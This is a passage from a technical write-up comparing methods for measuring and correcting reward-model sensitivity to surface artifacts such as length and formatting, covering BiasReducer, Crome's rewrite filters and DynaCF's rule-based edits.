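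Liu and colleagues handle shared artifacts differently in *BiasReducer*. They use lengthening and shortening rewrites to find the part of a reward model's internal representation that corresponds to length. A separate training term captures the changes that rewrites have in common, so that they aren't counted as length. The method is meant for correcting reward models rather than estimating an average effect. The term would also miss a change that occurs only when lengthening, since that change isn't common to all rewrites.

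### Filtering rewrites with a second model

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents Crome, a method for training reward models on rewritten answers. For each question, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) names five attributes that matter for quality, such as accuracy and clarity. It then writes better versions of the rejected answer and worse versions of the preferred one, changing one attribute at a time. Two filters reduce the data from about 21 times the original amount to about 3.5 times.

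The first filter uses a language model to mark each rewrite as a pass or a fail. This filter is also useful for measurement, because double rewriting does not itself catch failed flips. The analyst should apply it to both rewrites of each response and report how many responses it removes, since the estimate then covers only those that the rewriter can flip.

A rewrite can pass and still change something it wasn't meant to change. In one example about the causes of global warming, nine of ten rewrites passed. One that passed was supposed to improve only the clarity of the answer, but it also added a claim that deforestation reduces the earth's ability to absorb carbon dioxide and alters local weather.

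A stricter filter could reject such additions, but if it also rejected every rewrite with corrected typos, hardly any rewrites would be left. Filtering is therefore better suited to rare, large artifacts, such as GPT-4o's answer to the Task Rabbit question, and double rewriting to the small ones that occur almost everywhere. The two can be combined, which adds one or two checking calls per text.

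The second filter in Crome should not be used for measurement. A baseline reward model scores each pair, and Srivastava and colleagues keep only the pairs on which it is wrong or unsure. This helps training because the new reward model has more to learn from those pairs. But in measurement, the filter would select texts by the reward model's response to them, which is what the analyst wants to measure.

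Suppose the improved version scores 2.20 points higher in half of the pairs and 0.41 points higher in the other half, so the true average is 1.30. With the training loss described earlier, these differences correspond to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 that the improved version is better. Crome's threshold removes pairs that the baseline gets right with a probability of 0.8 or more. This would remove the first half of the pairs, and the measured effect would be 0.41.

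Crome also includes pairs that the reward model should score equally. Srivastava and colleagues tried paraphrases for this purpose, but note that a paraphrase may change the substance of an answer. They also propose degrading an attribute, restoring it, and labelling the result a tie with the original. This is close to training a reward model to score an original and its second rewrite equally. If a model learned this fully, the rewriter's polish would not affect its scores, and even single rewriting might then be accurate.

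Their preferred method pairs two answers to one question with an unrelated question, for which both are equally useless. This could serve as another placebo for helpfulness. The analyst would score the two existing rewrites as responses to an unrelated prompt, and any remaining difference would point to artifacts such as formatting. This requires no new rewrites, but it doesn't work for length or sentiment, which are still present under the wrong prompt. A reward model may also give irrelevant answers such low scores that the artifacts hardly affect them.

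### Editing by fixed rules

For some attributes, a script can do the rewriting instead of a language model. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to remove headings, bullets and emphasis, shorten redundant text, replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones, and delete repeated sentences. It uses separate, more cautious rules for mathematics and code.

The edits then have to pass several checks. Each edited answer must not be empty, must differ from the original, and must have a token overlap with the original of at least 0.55 (0.75 for code and 0.85 for mathematics). Edits to code and mathematics must also keep all the original numbers. An analyst could run the same checks on a language model's rewrites with almost no extra effort, but a one-word change from "able" to "unable" would pass all of them.

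In DynaCF, Liu and colleagues use the edited answers to test how strongly the reward model reacts to surface features during training, and then give less weight to the preference pairs that cause the strongest reactions. When they also trained on the edited answers directly, the average score over three benchmarks fell from 74.9 to 74.4 or 73.8, depending on the weight of the added examples.

Liu and colleagues' sensitivity score can't replace an estimate of the average effect, because it uses absolute changes. If removing bullets raises one answer's advantage over the rejected answer by 0.3 points and lowers another's by 0.3, the average absolute change is 0.3, but the average effect is zero. To estimate the average effect, an analyst would have to keep the signs of the changes. They also edit only the preferred answers, but a measurement should usually cover the rejected ones too.

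A rule that strips formatting won't also correct spelling, so an analyst can compare the edited text directly with the original. The rule needs no rewriting calls, and anyone can inspect it. But most of these rules only remove things, which gives an ATT and not an ATU, and no simple rule can make an answer more helpful. Rules can also damage a text, for example by making a list hard to read when they remove its bullets. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may sometimes remove useful information or leave part of the targeted feature in place.

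Rules can still help when a language model does the rewriting. If the counts show that GPT-4o adds more formatting in one direction than in the other, a script can strip the formatting from both rewrites before scoring. This removes one artifact, but the estimate then applies to unformatted text.
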